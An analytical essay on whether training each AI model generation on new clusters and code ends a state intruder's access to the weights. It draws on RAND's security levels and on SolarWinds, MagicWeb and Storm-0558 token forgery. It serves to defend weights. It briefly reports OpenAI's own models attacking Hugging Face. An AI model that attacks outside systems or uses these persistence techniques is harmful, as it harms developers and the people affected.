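# Whether new clusters and codebases for each model generation break an attacker's foothold

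## Footholds, model generations and the case for and against a clean break

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They often train a new model generation in a new data center, with rewritten training code and many new staff, and sometimes with a different cloud partner. A model generation here means a model from a new large training run. An update built on an existing base model belongs to the same generation as its base.

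These moves matter for computer security because intelligence services want the models, and a skilled intruder can go unnoticed in a company's systems for months. If the company then trains its next model on other machines with other code, the intruder may be left with passwords only to systems that nobody uses. But the intruder may also keep access, since a company that opens a new data center does not usually replace its login system, laptops and office network at the same time. If a developer could count on the move to end an intruder's access, it would get a large security benefit from every training run at no extra cost.

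### What a state would steal, and why it would stay

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A study of AI security by the US research institute RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into them: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). To run a stolen model, a thief would need both the weights and the architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training, but RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

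Stealing a model also lets the thief use it without the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, made this point in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The developer can monitor its customers' requests but not a copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief can train away any refusals the developer built in.

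There are signs of demand for such copies. In September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Copying models through customer access is also getting harder, as developers check their customers more closely and alter outputs so that rivals learn less from them. Anthropic expects this to make stealing weights more attractive by comparison.

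A stolen model becomes outdated, though, as newer ones are released. Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether this limits the value of stolen weights, and Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants them for. If countries are competing to have the best models for economic progress, it matters that the stolen model will soon fall behind, although Nevo thought a theft could still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worried more about abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so a few months later, when its developer has a better one.

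What a clean break could achieve depends on what the attacker wants. A new cluster does nothing to stop a thief who wants one dangerous capability and has already stolen the weights that provide it. A state that wants to keep pace with the leading developers needs the next model and the one after it, so lasting access is worth far more to it than a single theft. Even the thief who wants one capability has some reason to stay, because the first model good enough for the purpose may still be in training.

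An attacker with lasting access would also see things that a one-time thief never does. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", stronger than its public models, and told reporters that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Research results are also worth stealing. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a serious threat to cryptographic systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

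Even a single theft may take a long time. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its main security measures. Such limits help because two terabytes take about eighteen days to transfer at ten megabits a second, and six months at one megabit a second. An intruder who has to leak a model slowly to avoid setting off an alarm needs access that lasts that whole time.

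Some attackers have this kind of patience. Nevo's main example was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in software updates from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the US Treasury. Nevo said the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, and that a person directed each of the 200 intrusions by hand.

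### An invented intruder

A made-up case is the easiest way to distinguish four terms used below. Suppose an intruder working for a state has put malicious software on the laptop of an engineer at an AI developer. The intruder has also copied the engineer's login to the cluster, the thousands of linked machines on which the current model is training. The intruder also holds the key to a service account, which is an account used by software rather than by a person. Every night, software uses this account to move the latest snapshot of the model from the cluster to storage.

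The laptop, the login and the service account are each a *foothold*, which is anything that lets an intruder act inside an organisation's systems. An intruder with a foothold must still copy the weights to steal them. RAND's researchers noted that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to all of its weights, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that make copying hard. Of the three footholds, the service account brings the intruder closest to a copy, because it is used to read snapshots.

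The company then opens a new cluster and switches off the old one. The engineer signs in to the new cluster from the same laptop, which is still running the intruder's software. The copied login stops working if the old cluster kept its own list of users, but it may still work if both clusters use the same single sign-on, which lets one login give access to many systems. The new cluster also needs nightly snapshots, and an engineer in a hurry may move the service account over without changing its key. Any of these would be *carry-over*, access that continues into the new environment without a new intrusion.

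If all three footholds disappear with the old cluster, the intruder can start again, perhaps by deceiving a different engineer. This is *re-entry*, a new intrusion by an attacker who had lost access. The difference matters to a defender because re-entry takes the attacker more work and gives the defender another chance to catch them, whereas carry-over may take no extra work.

In an *eviction*, the company finds the intruder and removes all of the intruder's access in one planned operation. The security team searches for footholds it does not yet know of, then wipes the laptop, cancels the login and replaces the key at the same time, so that the intruder cannot use one foothold to repair another. Moving to a new cluster involves none of this planning, and the engineers who run the move may not know that an intruder exists. Arguing for a clean break amounts to claiming that an ordinary move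 removes all of the intruder's access by accident.

### The case for a clean break

The claim rests on four premises.

1. The developer retires the systems that hold the attacker's access before the next model's weights exist.
2. The new systems accept nothing that the attacker holds.
3. Nobody copies into the new environment anything that the attacker altered.
4. An attacker who has lost access cannot return in time to take the new weights.

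If all four are true, the intruder may get the current model but not its successor, and has to begin again with each generation.

The case for a clean break has considerable merit. Malicious software sits on particular machines. A cluster in another state, on hardware that another company owns, starts out with none of the intruder's tools on it, and none will get there unless some person or process connects the two environments. The intruder also loses the benefit of much of what they have learned. It takes months of quiet work to find out where a company keeps its snapshots, which accounts can read them and what triggers the alarms, and much of that knowledge is of little use in a cluster with a different layout and different software.

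Stolen credentials (the passwords, keys, tokens and certificates that systems accept as proof of identity) are also becoming less durable. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its weights, which a security blogger reviews in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They include physical security keys, authorization of each device, hourly reauthentication for privileged cloud identities, and rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations. Under rules like these, a copied password is not enough, and a copied session soon expires. An intruder who needs the old network to pass such checks will struggle to keep access once that network is shut down.

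Developers change their training code all the time, and engineers who rewrite it for new chips may remove an intruder's modification without noticing it. An attacker who loses access also has little time to regain it. If the aim is to keep pace with the frontier, a model loses value to the attacker within months of its completion, and the manual work that the SolarWinds intruders put into each target suggests that a careful operation is slow and expensive to repeat.

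The argument is attractive because it does not depend on detecting the intruder. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for over a year in organisations with large security teams, so a company that acts only after finding such people may wait a very long time. If the premises hold, replacing systems on a schedule removes the intruders' access even if the company never learns they were there.

### The case against

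The opposing argument is shorter. The defender needs all four premises to hold, and the attacker needs only one to fail.

Suppose each of the four premises has a 90 percent chance of holding in a given move, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so roughly one intruder in three reaches the next generation. At 80 percent each, the chance of a clean break falls to 41 percent. To be 90 percent confident of a clean break, the developer needs to be more than 97 percent confident in each premise.

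The four premises are probably not independent. A company that is careless about old keys is likely to be careless about old code too. When failures cluster like this, the chance that all four premises hold is somewhat higher than multiplying their probabilities implies. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of a clean break is between 60 and 90 percent, however the failures are related, and it reaches 90 only if all four premises fail in the same moves.

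The calculation also has to be repeated for every generation. If an intruder gets through each move with probability *c*, and nobody discovers the intruder in between, the expected number of further generations the intruder reaches is *c*/(1 − *c*). With *c* at one third, that is half a generation. If a successful break depends on four independent premises, each 80 percent likely to hold, *c* is 59 percent and the expected number is nearly one and a half. So even an unreliable break is worth having, because it reduces the number of generations an intruder can expect to reach, but a developer cannot rely on it to keep the intruder out.

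Nevo used the same kind of reasoning about staff. If fifty employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98 percent sure that each of them would not steal them, the chance that all fifty are honest is only a little over a third. Insiders are a particular problem for the clean-break argument because the company issues them new logins, so an employee who works for a foreign state does not need to carry stolen access across.

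Each premise has an evident weakness. Weights exist from the first snapshot of a training run, long before release. RAND also assumed that commercial models must stay online around the clock, so the systems that serve the old model may keep running while the new one trains. The SolarWinds case shows how alterations can get back in after a rebuild. The backdoor arrived inside a genuine update from a trusted supplier, so an organisation that built a new network in those months and installed the update would have installed the backdoor too.

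Still, one failure is not always enough for the attacker. An old server left running helps the attacker only if it can reach the new weights or if the new systems trust something on it. A service account that survives the move matters only if the intruder has its key. An intruder who keeps a foothold inside the company must still get past whatever protects the weights themselves. The opposing argument shows that a clean break is fragile, but whether breaks usually fail depends on how often companies leave each kind of gap and how often intruders can use it.

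### How well developers can keep a state out

Both arguments depend on who the attacker is. A criminal gang that loses its access may move on to an easier target, but a foreign intelligence service probably will not. RAND's study supplies the usual scale for comparing attackers. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill. They listed the known ways to reach a model's weights, and experts estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. The study also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which rate a developer's protection of its weights by the most capable attackers it can stop. Faisal explains that a developer at SL3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing. Only SL4 and SL5 address attackers who work for a government.

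On December 4, 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise grade, since outsiders cannot see much of what separates one level from the next. But Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined security at both developers, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3".

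Anthropic concedes the main point, which narrows the dispute. In its August 2026 risk report, it placed sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of novel zero-days (flaws not yet publicly reported, which defenders have had no chance to fix) outside the scope of its current protections. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed those protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar. Faisal adds that the company says it is investing heavily to meet it. Anthropic calls its current tier of protection ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The name comes from its own policy, not RAND's scale, although the two describe a similar sort of attacker. Anthropic also described the measures as protection against non-state attackers in its May 2025 report, so its stated aim on this point did not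 change in fifteen months.

Recent break-ins support the same conclusion. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had got into OpenAI with Claude's help. The operation wasn't hostile, since they were taking part in a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). But it suggests that gaining a first foothold at a leading developer can take fewer people than one might suppose. US officials also suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool named Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The tool can automate attacks and lets its users target many organisations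 at once. If such automation spreads, starting again after a move will take an attacker much less effort than it took the people who ran the SolarWinds operation by hand.

This affects the case for a clean break in two opposing ways. A developer that cannot stop a state from getting in the first time has little reason to be confident that it can stop the same state from getting in again, which weakens the premise about return even before anyone examines the developer's login systems. The same developer also has more to gain from a break that works, because it has to assume that somebody may already be inside. RAND's levels do not settle which consideration weighs more. They grade a developer's resistance to theft, and two companies at the same level could differ greatly in how long an intruder's access lasts and how much of it survives a move.

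Rosen's proposed remedies happen to correspond closely to the premises. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that they are isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. Isolation would make it harder for a locked-out attacker to return, supplier controls would reduce the chance of installing altered software, and narrower access would leave fewer logins worth stealing. All three would also slow model development, which is presumably why the companies have not gone further already, whereas they move to new machines anyway.

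But a new cluster is also a new place to break into. One reason Anthropic gave for expecting weights to become harder to protect is that new computing capacity keeps coming online at different providers, some with better security than others. An intruder who loses every foothold in an old, well-defended data center may find the next one easier to enter.

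## What developers replace between generations and what they keep

The first premise holds only if the developer retires every system that gives the intruder access, and does so before the next model's weights exist. Companies buy, build and replace the layers of a training environment at different times, so how a move affects an intruder depends on which layer the intruder is in.

### The layers of a training environment

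The building and the hardware are the bottom layer. An intruder can keep access at this layer through someone who works at the site or through a tampered device. This access ends when the developer moves its work elsewhere and leaves the hardware behind.

Most developers rent at least some of their machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Administrators use the developer's cloud account with that provider to create machines, set up storage and decide who may use them. An intruder with an administrator's rights in the account can generally reach whatever the developer creates under it, including a cluster in a new building. Moving to a new provider does more to shut the intruder out than opening a new building under the old account, because the intruder has no access at the new provider yet. The old account remains a risk for as long as it stays open.

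Cluster software decides which program runs on which machine. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that keeps a record of who may run what. An intruder could keep access by adding an entry to that record or leaving a program running among thousands of legitimate ones. A fresh installation starts with a clean record and nothing running, so the intruder normally loses this access when the old installation is shut down, unless engineers copy the old settings across.

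The training code is the program that produces the model. An intruder who can change it can run their own instructions on the cluster, and one who can only read it still learns the developer's secret methods. A company that says it rewrote its codebase may have replaced every line of the training code but kept the same repository (the store that holds the code and its history) and every account that can read or change it. In that case, the rewrite may remove an intruder's changes to the code, but a stolen repository login still works.

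The build system turns code from the repository into the software that the clusters run. It needs its own credentials to do this, so an intruder who controls it may be able to reach many other systems. A new cluster often gets its software from the existing build system, and the intruder then keeps their access.

Developers usually save snapshots of the weights to storage separate from the training machines, so that they can restart a run after a failure. An intruder may have only permission to read that storage. If the new cluster saves to the same storage account, that permission covers the next model too. If the developer opens a new account and sets up every permission from scratch, the old permission gives access only to old models.

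The login system, or identity provider, confirms the identity of staff to most of the other layers. As with the copied login in the invented case, an intruder's access to it can last for as long as new clusters rely on the same provider, and the intruder may be able to forge logins as well as steal them. Staff laptops and the office network are outside the data center. Companies normally wipe or replace laptops on a schedule unrelated to training runs. An intruder on the office network may be able to learn that a new cluster exists by seeing staff start to connect to it.

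### New sites that open beside old ones

OpenAI has changed where it trains its models. Its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described research systems that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation in training) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on that many GPUs, PC Gamer reported, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

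But OpenAI still has a great many systems at Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, judging by how much it pays the company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of the $34 billion in costs on OpenAI's income statement went to Microsoft.

Anthropic's contracts are an even clearer case of adding computing capacity rather than replacing it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Anthropic's $30 billion Azure commitment to November 18, 2025, and its agreement with Google and Broadcom for Google's AI chips to April 6, 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, the clusters of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. It will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. InterCapital lists Anthropic's Amazon contract as running for ten years from 2026,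 and the Google and Broadcom agreement as running from 2027 to 2031.

These terms overlap for years. If a developer began a new generation every six months, the SpaceX agreement alone would span six generations. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described Anthropic's use of several suppliers as deliberate, so signing with a new one gives it no particular reason to close its account with an old one. The same analyst distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits, so the signing dates do not show when Anthropic began using any of these sites, or which it uses for training and which for serving customers.

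According to the SpaceX filing, there was a second Colossus by May 2026, and the first was still in use, partly by xAI's competitor Anthropic. An attacker who broke into the systems that run the older site to look for xAI's models might therefore still have been there when Anthropic's work arrived, a possibility that the case for a clean break does not consider. Whether that access would have helped the attacker depends on how well the operator separates its tenants.

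Google is the hardest of the large developers to assess. It designs its own chips and owns data centers, so there are few outside contracts that would show when it moves to new clusters. It may well run the machines in new buildings under the same internal accounts and tools as the old ones, but this is a guess.

Companies have little reason to announce that they have emptied a cluster, so the lack of such announcements is only weak evidence that old clusters stay in use. The long contracts are better evidence. An intruder in an old cluster keeps their access while it stays in use. They still have to reach the new cluster, but they may be able to use the routes that engineers must open to copy code, data and often weights between the two.

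Developers can leave a site completely. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, and if Anthropic left and deleted its accounts at Colossus, an intruder who relied on those accounts would lose that access. This would satisfy the first premise only if the intruder had no other access and the next model's weights did not yet exist anywhere.

### Meta's claim to have started again

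Meta has made the strongest public claim to a fresh start. On April 8, 2026, it released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit Mark Zuckerberg announced in June 2025 with Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang wrote on X that Meta had rebuilt from scratch its AI stack, the systems that produce a model. The rebuild included "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines", according to The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026). If Wang meant every layer of the stack, Muse Spark would be an excellent example of a model built without reusing earlier systems.

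In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta claimed to have rebuilt its pretraining stack over nine months. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The announcement also mentioned a "ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", but the improvements it listed were to model architecture (the design of the network), optimization (the method for adjusting its weights) and data curation (the choice of training data). Meta could have made all of these changes on its existing machines, with staff signing in as they always had. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta claimed to have rebuilt its AI stack from the ground up, a broader claim than Meta's statement about pretraining.

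Wang's "new infrastructure" presumably refers to something more, perhaps new clusters or new software for running them, but neither Wang's statement nor Meta's announcement specifies what. Meta named a new data center, Hyperion, as one of its investments in further scaling, but did not say it trained Muse Spark there. The announcement doesn't mention the login system, laptops or the office network.

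Meta also changed many of the people. According to Fortune (2026), Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from the ground up. But the new lab was not isolated from the rest of the company. Fortune reported in April that another unit works with it to build what an internal memo called a "data engine" for the models, and people who supply a lab with data need some connection to its systems. The rebuild is good evidence that a developer can replace much of its training code within a year, but it is not evidence that Meta replaced anything else.

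### What OpenAI has said about the layers it shares

Several of OpenAI's own accounts cover the layers that a new cluster is least likely to replace, but the fullest is a post from June 2024. OpenAI wrote in it that its identity system was built on Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and that AccessManager, a program OpenAI had written, managed what each person could use. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set period. OpenAI described these as controls for a series of research environments and did not tie them to a particular cluster in the post.

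In one respect, expiring permissions do more against an intruder than a new cluster would, because permission to read the weights lapses on a set date even if the company moves nothing. But an employee whose account the intruder has taken over may renew the permission for their own work, which would restore the intruder's access.

OpenAI also kept its infrastructure settings as code, and software enforced them on every change, usually several times a day. This helps undo changes that an intruder makes directly on a machine. It also makes it easy to set up a new cluster from the same files as the old one, and the new cluster would then have any permission the intruder had added to those files. Adding one would not have been simple, because OpenAI required more than one person to approve changes to the files.

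*Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Calvin French-Owen worked as an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and published an essay about it that July. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes French-Owen's description of a "giant monorepo", a single repository for many projects, mostly in Python. It contained libraries by engineers with ten years at Google and throwaway notebooks by people who had just finished a PhD. French-Owen also wrote that most ideas start as small experiments, and that the promising ones go into a larger training run.

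If OpenAI works that way, it changes its training code constantly but never rewrites it from scratch. The code for the next model develops from experiments that staff have been running for months, so an intruder who can read those experiments may learn a lot about the model before its main training run begins.

French-Owen worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, so the description may fit product code better than research code, but there is some reason to think it covers both. Lockwood, who collects OpenAI's public statements about its software, also lists a private monorepo. OpenAI also asked for experience with large monorepos in an undated job listing for work on the build system and test pipelines that its researchers use. The people who run such tools also work in standing teams. In July, Ojstersek interviewed two of their leaders for *How OpenAI Builds Infrastructure Teams* (2026).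 One was responsible for applied infrastructure and the other for data infrastructure, and neither job was tied to a single model.

The essay's only possible reference to logins is French-Owen's mention of "an effort to consolidate auth identity at the edge" (reproduced in Hasnain, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). This probably means checking who a user is at the point where a request enters OpenAI's systems, and it may concern customers rather than staff.

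Cluster software is harder to classify, because a developer can install a fresh copy of the same product. Lockwood notes that OpenAI has used Kubernetes on its large training clusters. Cisco (2026), which has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote that the same open-source networking software underlies the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An intruder may therefore find much of the new cluster familiar even if the developer changes provider. That weakens the case for a clean break, which relies partly on the assumption that knowledge of the old cluster would be of little use in the new one. Other tools may change more. OpenAI used Ray, a program for spreading work over many machines, to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Lockwood found it unclear whether the company has trained anything with it since.

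OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) is the most recent account of the company's research clusters. OpenAI was tightening its research environments after its own models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time. It was also moving work into new, more isolated environments. OpenAI wanted to contain its models, but these changes would also hinder a human intruder, because shared services and standing privileges are just as useful to one.

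The dates in this account cast doubt on the first premise. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so Astra's weights existed by then. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of research workloads on hold until it could move them and bring them up to the new standard. It was therefore still replacing parts of the environment after the weights it most wanted to protect existed. The August account does not describe the staff login system, and the details from June 2024 are now two and a half years old.

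### Why releases are a poor guide

One pretraining run can lead to several releases, so a new release is not necessarily a new generation with its own new environment. After pretraining, developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and they can repeat this on the same base model. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, three months after the original. The version number and short interval suggest but do not confirm that it was an update on the same base.

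Counting releases can also miss training runs. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", for example, would not appear in any list of releases.

GPT-6 Astra is one of the 2026 models with the strongest evidence of being a new generation. OpenAI said it came from the company's largest training run to date, and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, listed pretraining among the major investments in the model. The evidence for Muse Spark is also strong, because its pretraining stack was rebuilt. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is much weaker. gentic.news' *OpenAI Finishes GPT-5.5 'Spud' Pretraining, Halts Sora for Compute* (2026), a machine-written article from April 5, reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a new base model that was likely to become GPT-5.5. If that is right, OpenAI finished one base model by early April and launched a model from another large run five months later. No comparable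 evidence links a particular 2026 release from Google or xAI to a new run.

The best-dated evidence for Anthropic is a November announcement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That run has not yet begun. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei gave two main reasons, the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The first premise requires this order of events, with the security work done before the weights exist. But Anthropic had to postpone a run to achieve it, which suggests that its usual schedule would not have left enough time.

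Developers also copy a model's weights to other machines during reinforcement learning and deployment. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at tasks, and the machines running it need a copy of the weights. This phase can be very large. In August, OpenAI was holding back what it called its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers then copy the finished model to the systems that serve customers. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained Astra in Texas but planned to offer it through Amazon's cloud as well as its own service, which presumably puts a copy on Amazon's machines. Microsoft, in an undated post, described ChatGPT as running on Azure's Kubernetes and database services.

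An intruder in the systems that serve the old model may therefore be able to get the new one without breaking in again. If the developer keeps those systems, it will eventually bring the new weights to them, though the intruder will get the model later than someone at the new training site would. To satisfy the first premise, a developer would have to replace its serving systems as well.

On this evidence, the first premise probably fails in most moves. Developers train new generations on new machines and rewrite a lot of code to do it, but they also keep using old sites and suppliers for years. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether logins and weight storage change at all. The table sorts the layers by what seems to happen to them between generations. "Usually" is a judgement based on a few companies' statements, since nobody has published a count of moves.

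| Layer | Between generations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Usually replaced in large part | Meta rebuilt its pretraining stack in the nine months before April 2026. French-Owen described a steady flow of experiments into bigger runs at OpenAI in 2025. |
| Building and hardware | Sometimes replaced, often added to | OpenAI trained Astra at its Texas site in 2026. Anthropic added several suppliers in 2025 and 2026. The first Colossus stayed in use after the second opened. |
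| Cluster software | Sometimes replaced, often with the same product | OpenAI described Kubernetes in 2024. Cisco reported shared networking software across the large clouds in 2026. |
| Cloud account | Usually kept, with others added | Anthropic's contracts overlap for years, according to InterCapital. OpenAI still paid Microsoft more than any other compute supplier, according to capefearadvisors. |
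| Code repository and build system | Usually kept | French-Owen described one large repository in 2025. OpenAI sought staff to look after its research build system (undated). |
| Weight storage | Unknown | OpenAI described storage accounts on Azure in 2024 and has given no comparable detail since. |
| Login system | Unknown, probably kept | OpenAI described Entra ID in 2024. Neither its August 2026 account nor Meta's Muse Spark announcement mentions a new staff login system. |
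| Staff laptops | Unknown, probably kept | No direct evidence from any of the five developers. Companies normally replace laptops on a separate schedule. |
| Office network | Unknown, probably kept | No direct evidence from any of the five developers. A new data center does not require a new office network. |

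## Identity systems that admit the same people to old and new clusters

The second premise, that the new systems accept nothing the intruder holds, may well be false because developers probably keep the same login system from one model generation to the next.

### How one login opens many clusters

Logging in to a cluster through single sign-on usually takes five steps.

1. An engineer opens the cluster's login page, which redirects the engineer's browser to the identity provider.
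2. The identity provider asks for proof of identity, such as a password and a physical security key. It may also check that the laptop belongs to the company.
3. The provider writes a short message called a token, which contains the engineer's name, permissions and an expiry time. It signs the token with a secret number, the signing key.
4. The browser passes the token to the cluster. The cluster checks the signature with the provider's public key, a matching number that can confirm signatures but cannot create them.
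5. If the signature is valid and the token has not expired, the cluster lets the engineer in.

The cluster never receives the engineer's password. In many designs it also doesn't check with the identity provider that the token is genuine, and relies on the signature as proof. Someone with a copy of the signing key can therefore skip step 2, where the checks on passwords, security keys and laptops take place, and forge a token in any employee's name that the cluster cannot distinguish from a real one.

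Administrators connect a new cluster to an existing identity provider mostly by giving the cluster the provider's address and public key. Suppose an intruder copies the provider's private signing key in March and the company opens a new cluster in September. Unless the company has replaced the key by then, the intruder can forge a token that the cluster will accept on its first day, even if the hardware, cloud partner and training code are all new. The intruder must also name somebody with permission to use the cluster, which is easy to find out, and have a network route to it, which may be hard to get.

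An intruder who takes over the identity provider's server can get the same result without copying the key, by having the server sign tokens. Stealing a single engineer's token gives the intruder much less, because it carries only that engineer's permissions and soon expires.

### From office servers into Microsoft's cloud

The SolarWinds intruders used forged tokens to get from their victims' own networks into Microsoft's cloud, where many organisations keep their email. *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the steps. Some victims ran their identity provider on their own servers, using Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). The intruders gained administrator rights in the victim's network and targeted the means of signing tokens on the AD FS server.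 They then forged tokens, which the cloud accepted without checking them against the identity provider.

The NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) reports that some intruders created their own keys or even a fake single sign-on system. The agency stressed that these attacks did not exploit a flaw in the design of single sign-on. A cloud service that accepts a company's logins relies on the company's servers to issue them only to legitimate users.

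Another company ran the SolarWinds victims' cloud accounts, on different hardware in different buildings. The intruders still got in because the victims had set up the cloud to accept any login token their own server signed. The case shows that access can cross from one environment into another through a shared login system. For an AI developer, the closest parallel is a cluster rented from a new cloud partner.

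The victims' cloud accounts presumably existed before the theft, so this case does not quite prove that a stolen key works on systems built afterward. But the cloud checked the signature, not when the victim had connected the service, so a service added a week later would have been just as exposed.

CISA found that the intruders had also added their own credentials to existing service accounts, which let them stay in the cloud without forging more tokens. If a victim had only replaced its signing key, those credentials would have kept working.

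Microsoft found another technique, which it named MagicWeb, while helping a client respond to an intrusion by the same Russian group (Microsoft, 2022). The intruders already had administrator access to the client's AD FS server, and they replaced one of its program files with an altered copy. When an intruder presented a certificate containing a special marker, the altered server skipped its normal checks and produced a token for whichever user the intruder named. The token could also mark the user as having passed multifactor authentication (a check beyond the password). The intruders could get around the client's rules on roles, devices and networks without stealing the signing key. Replacing the key would not have stopped them, because the altered server would have used the new one.

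Microsoft thought the group might have installed MagicWeb to keep its access during a clean-up that could otherwise have evicted it. If so, the intruders expected the victim to replace a good deal and chose a component they thought would stay. Intruders who reasoned the same way would target the login system at an AI developer that regularly opens new clusters. But MagicWeb required administrator rights on one of the best-guarded servers in an organisation, which most intruders never obtain, and Microsoft described its use as highly targeted.

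Microsoft recommended isolating AD FS servers, restricting access to dedicated administrator accounts and, preferably, moving to Microsoft's cloud login service. Microsoft sells that service, but the advice is sensible because an intruder in a company's office network cannot copy a signing key that is not stored there. A young AI company may never have run an AD FS server.

Companies that move only partway keep some of the risk. In the 2025 slides *Advanced AD to Entra ID lateral movement techniques*, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema listed several components on company servers that could still give an intruder access to Microsoft's cloud directory. One is a certificate that a company's own mail server uses to sign in to Microsoft's cloud mail service.

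### A signing key from 2016

When an organisation rents a login service, the supplier holds the signing key and may lose it. In May and June 2023 a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read email at 22 organisations using tokens forged with one of Microsoft's keys. The victims included the US State and Commerce departments, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

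Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its engineers replaced such keys by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process, and it had no system to warn staff about active old keys. So the key still worked in May 2023, about seven years after its creation. A developer that began a new model generation every six months would go through about fourteen in that time.

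AI developers have a similar reason to put off replacing a key. A mistake can lock out staff and software across the company, and few people would want to risk that during a large training run.

The 2016 key should have given access only to consumer accounts. But Microsoft had set up a shared service that listed the active keys of both its consumer and business login systems, and it had not properly updated the software that applications used to tell the two apart, so business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The business login system already replaced its own keys automatically, but that did not protect against a key from the older system. A developer could make the same kind of mistake by giving a new cluster its own identity provider while the cluster's software still accepted tokens from the old one.

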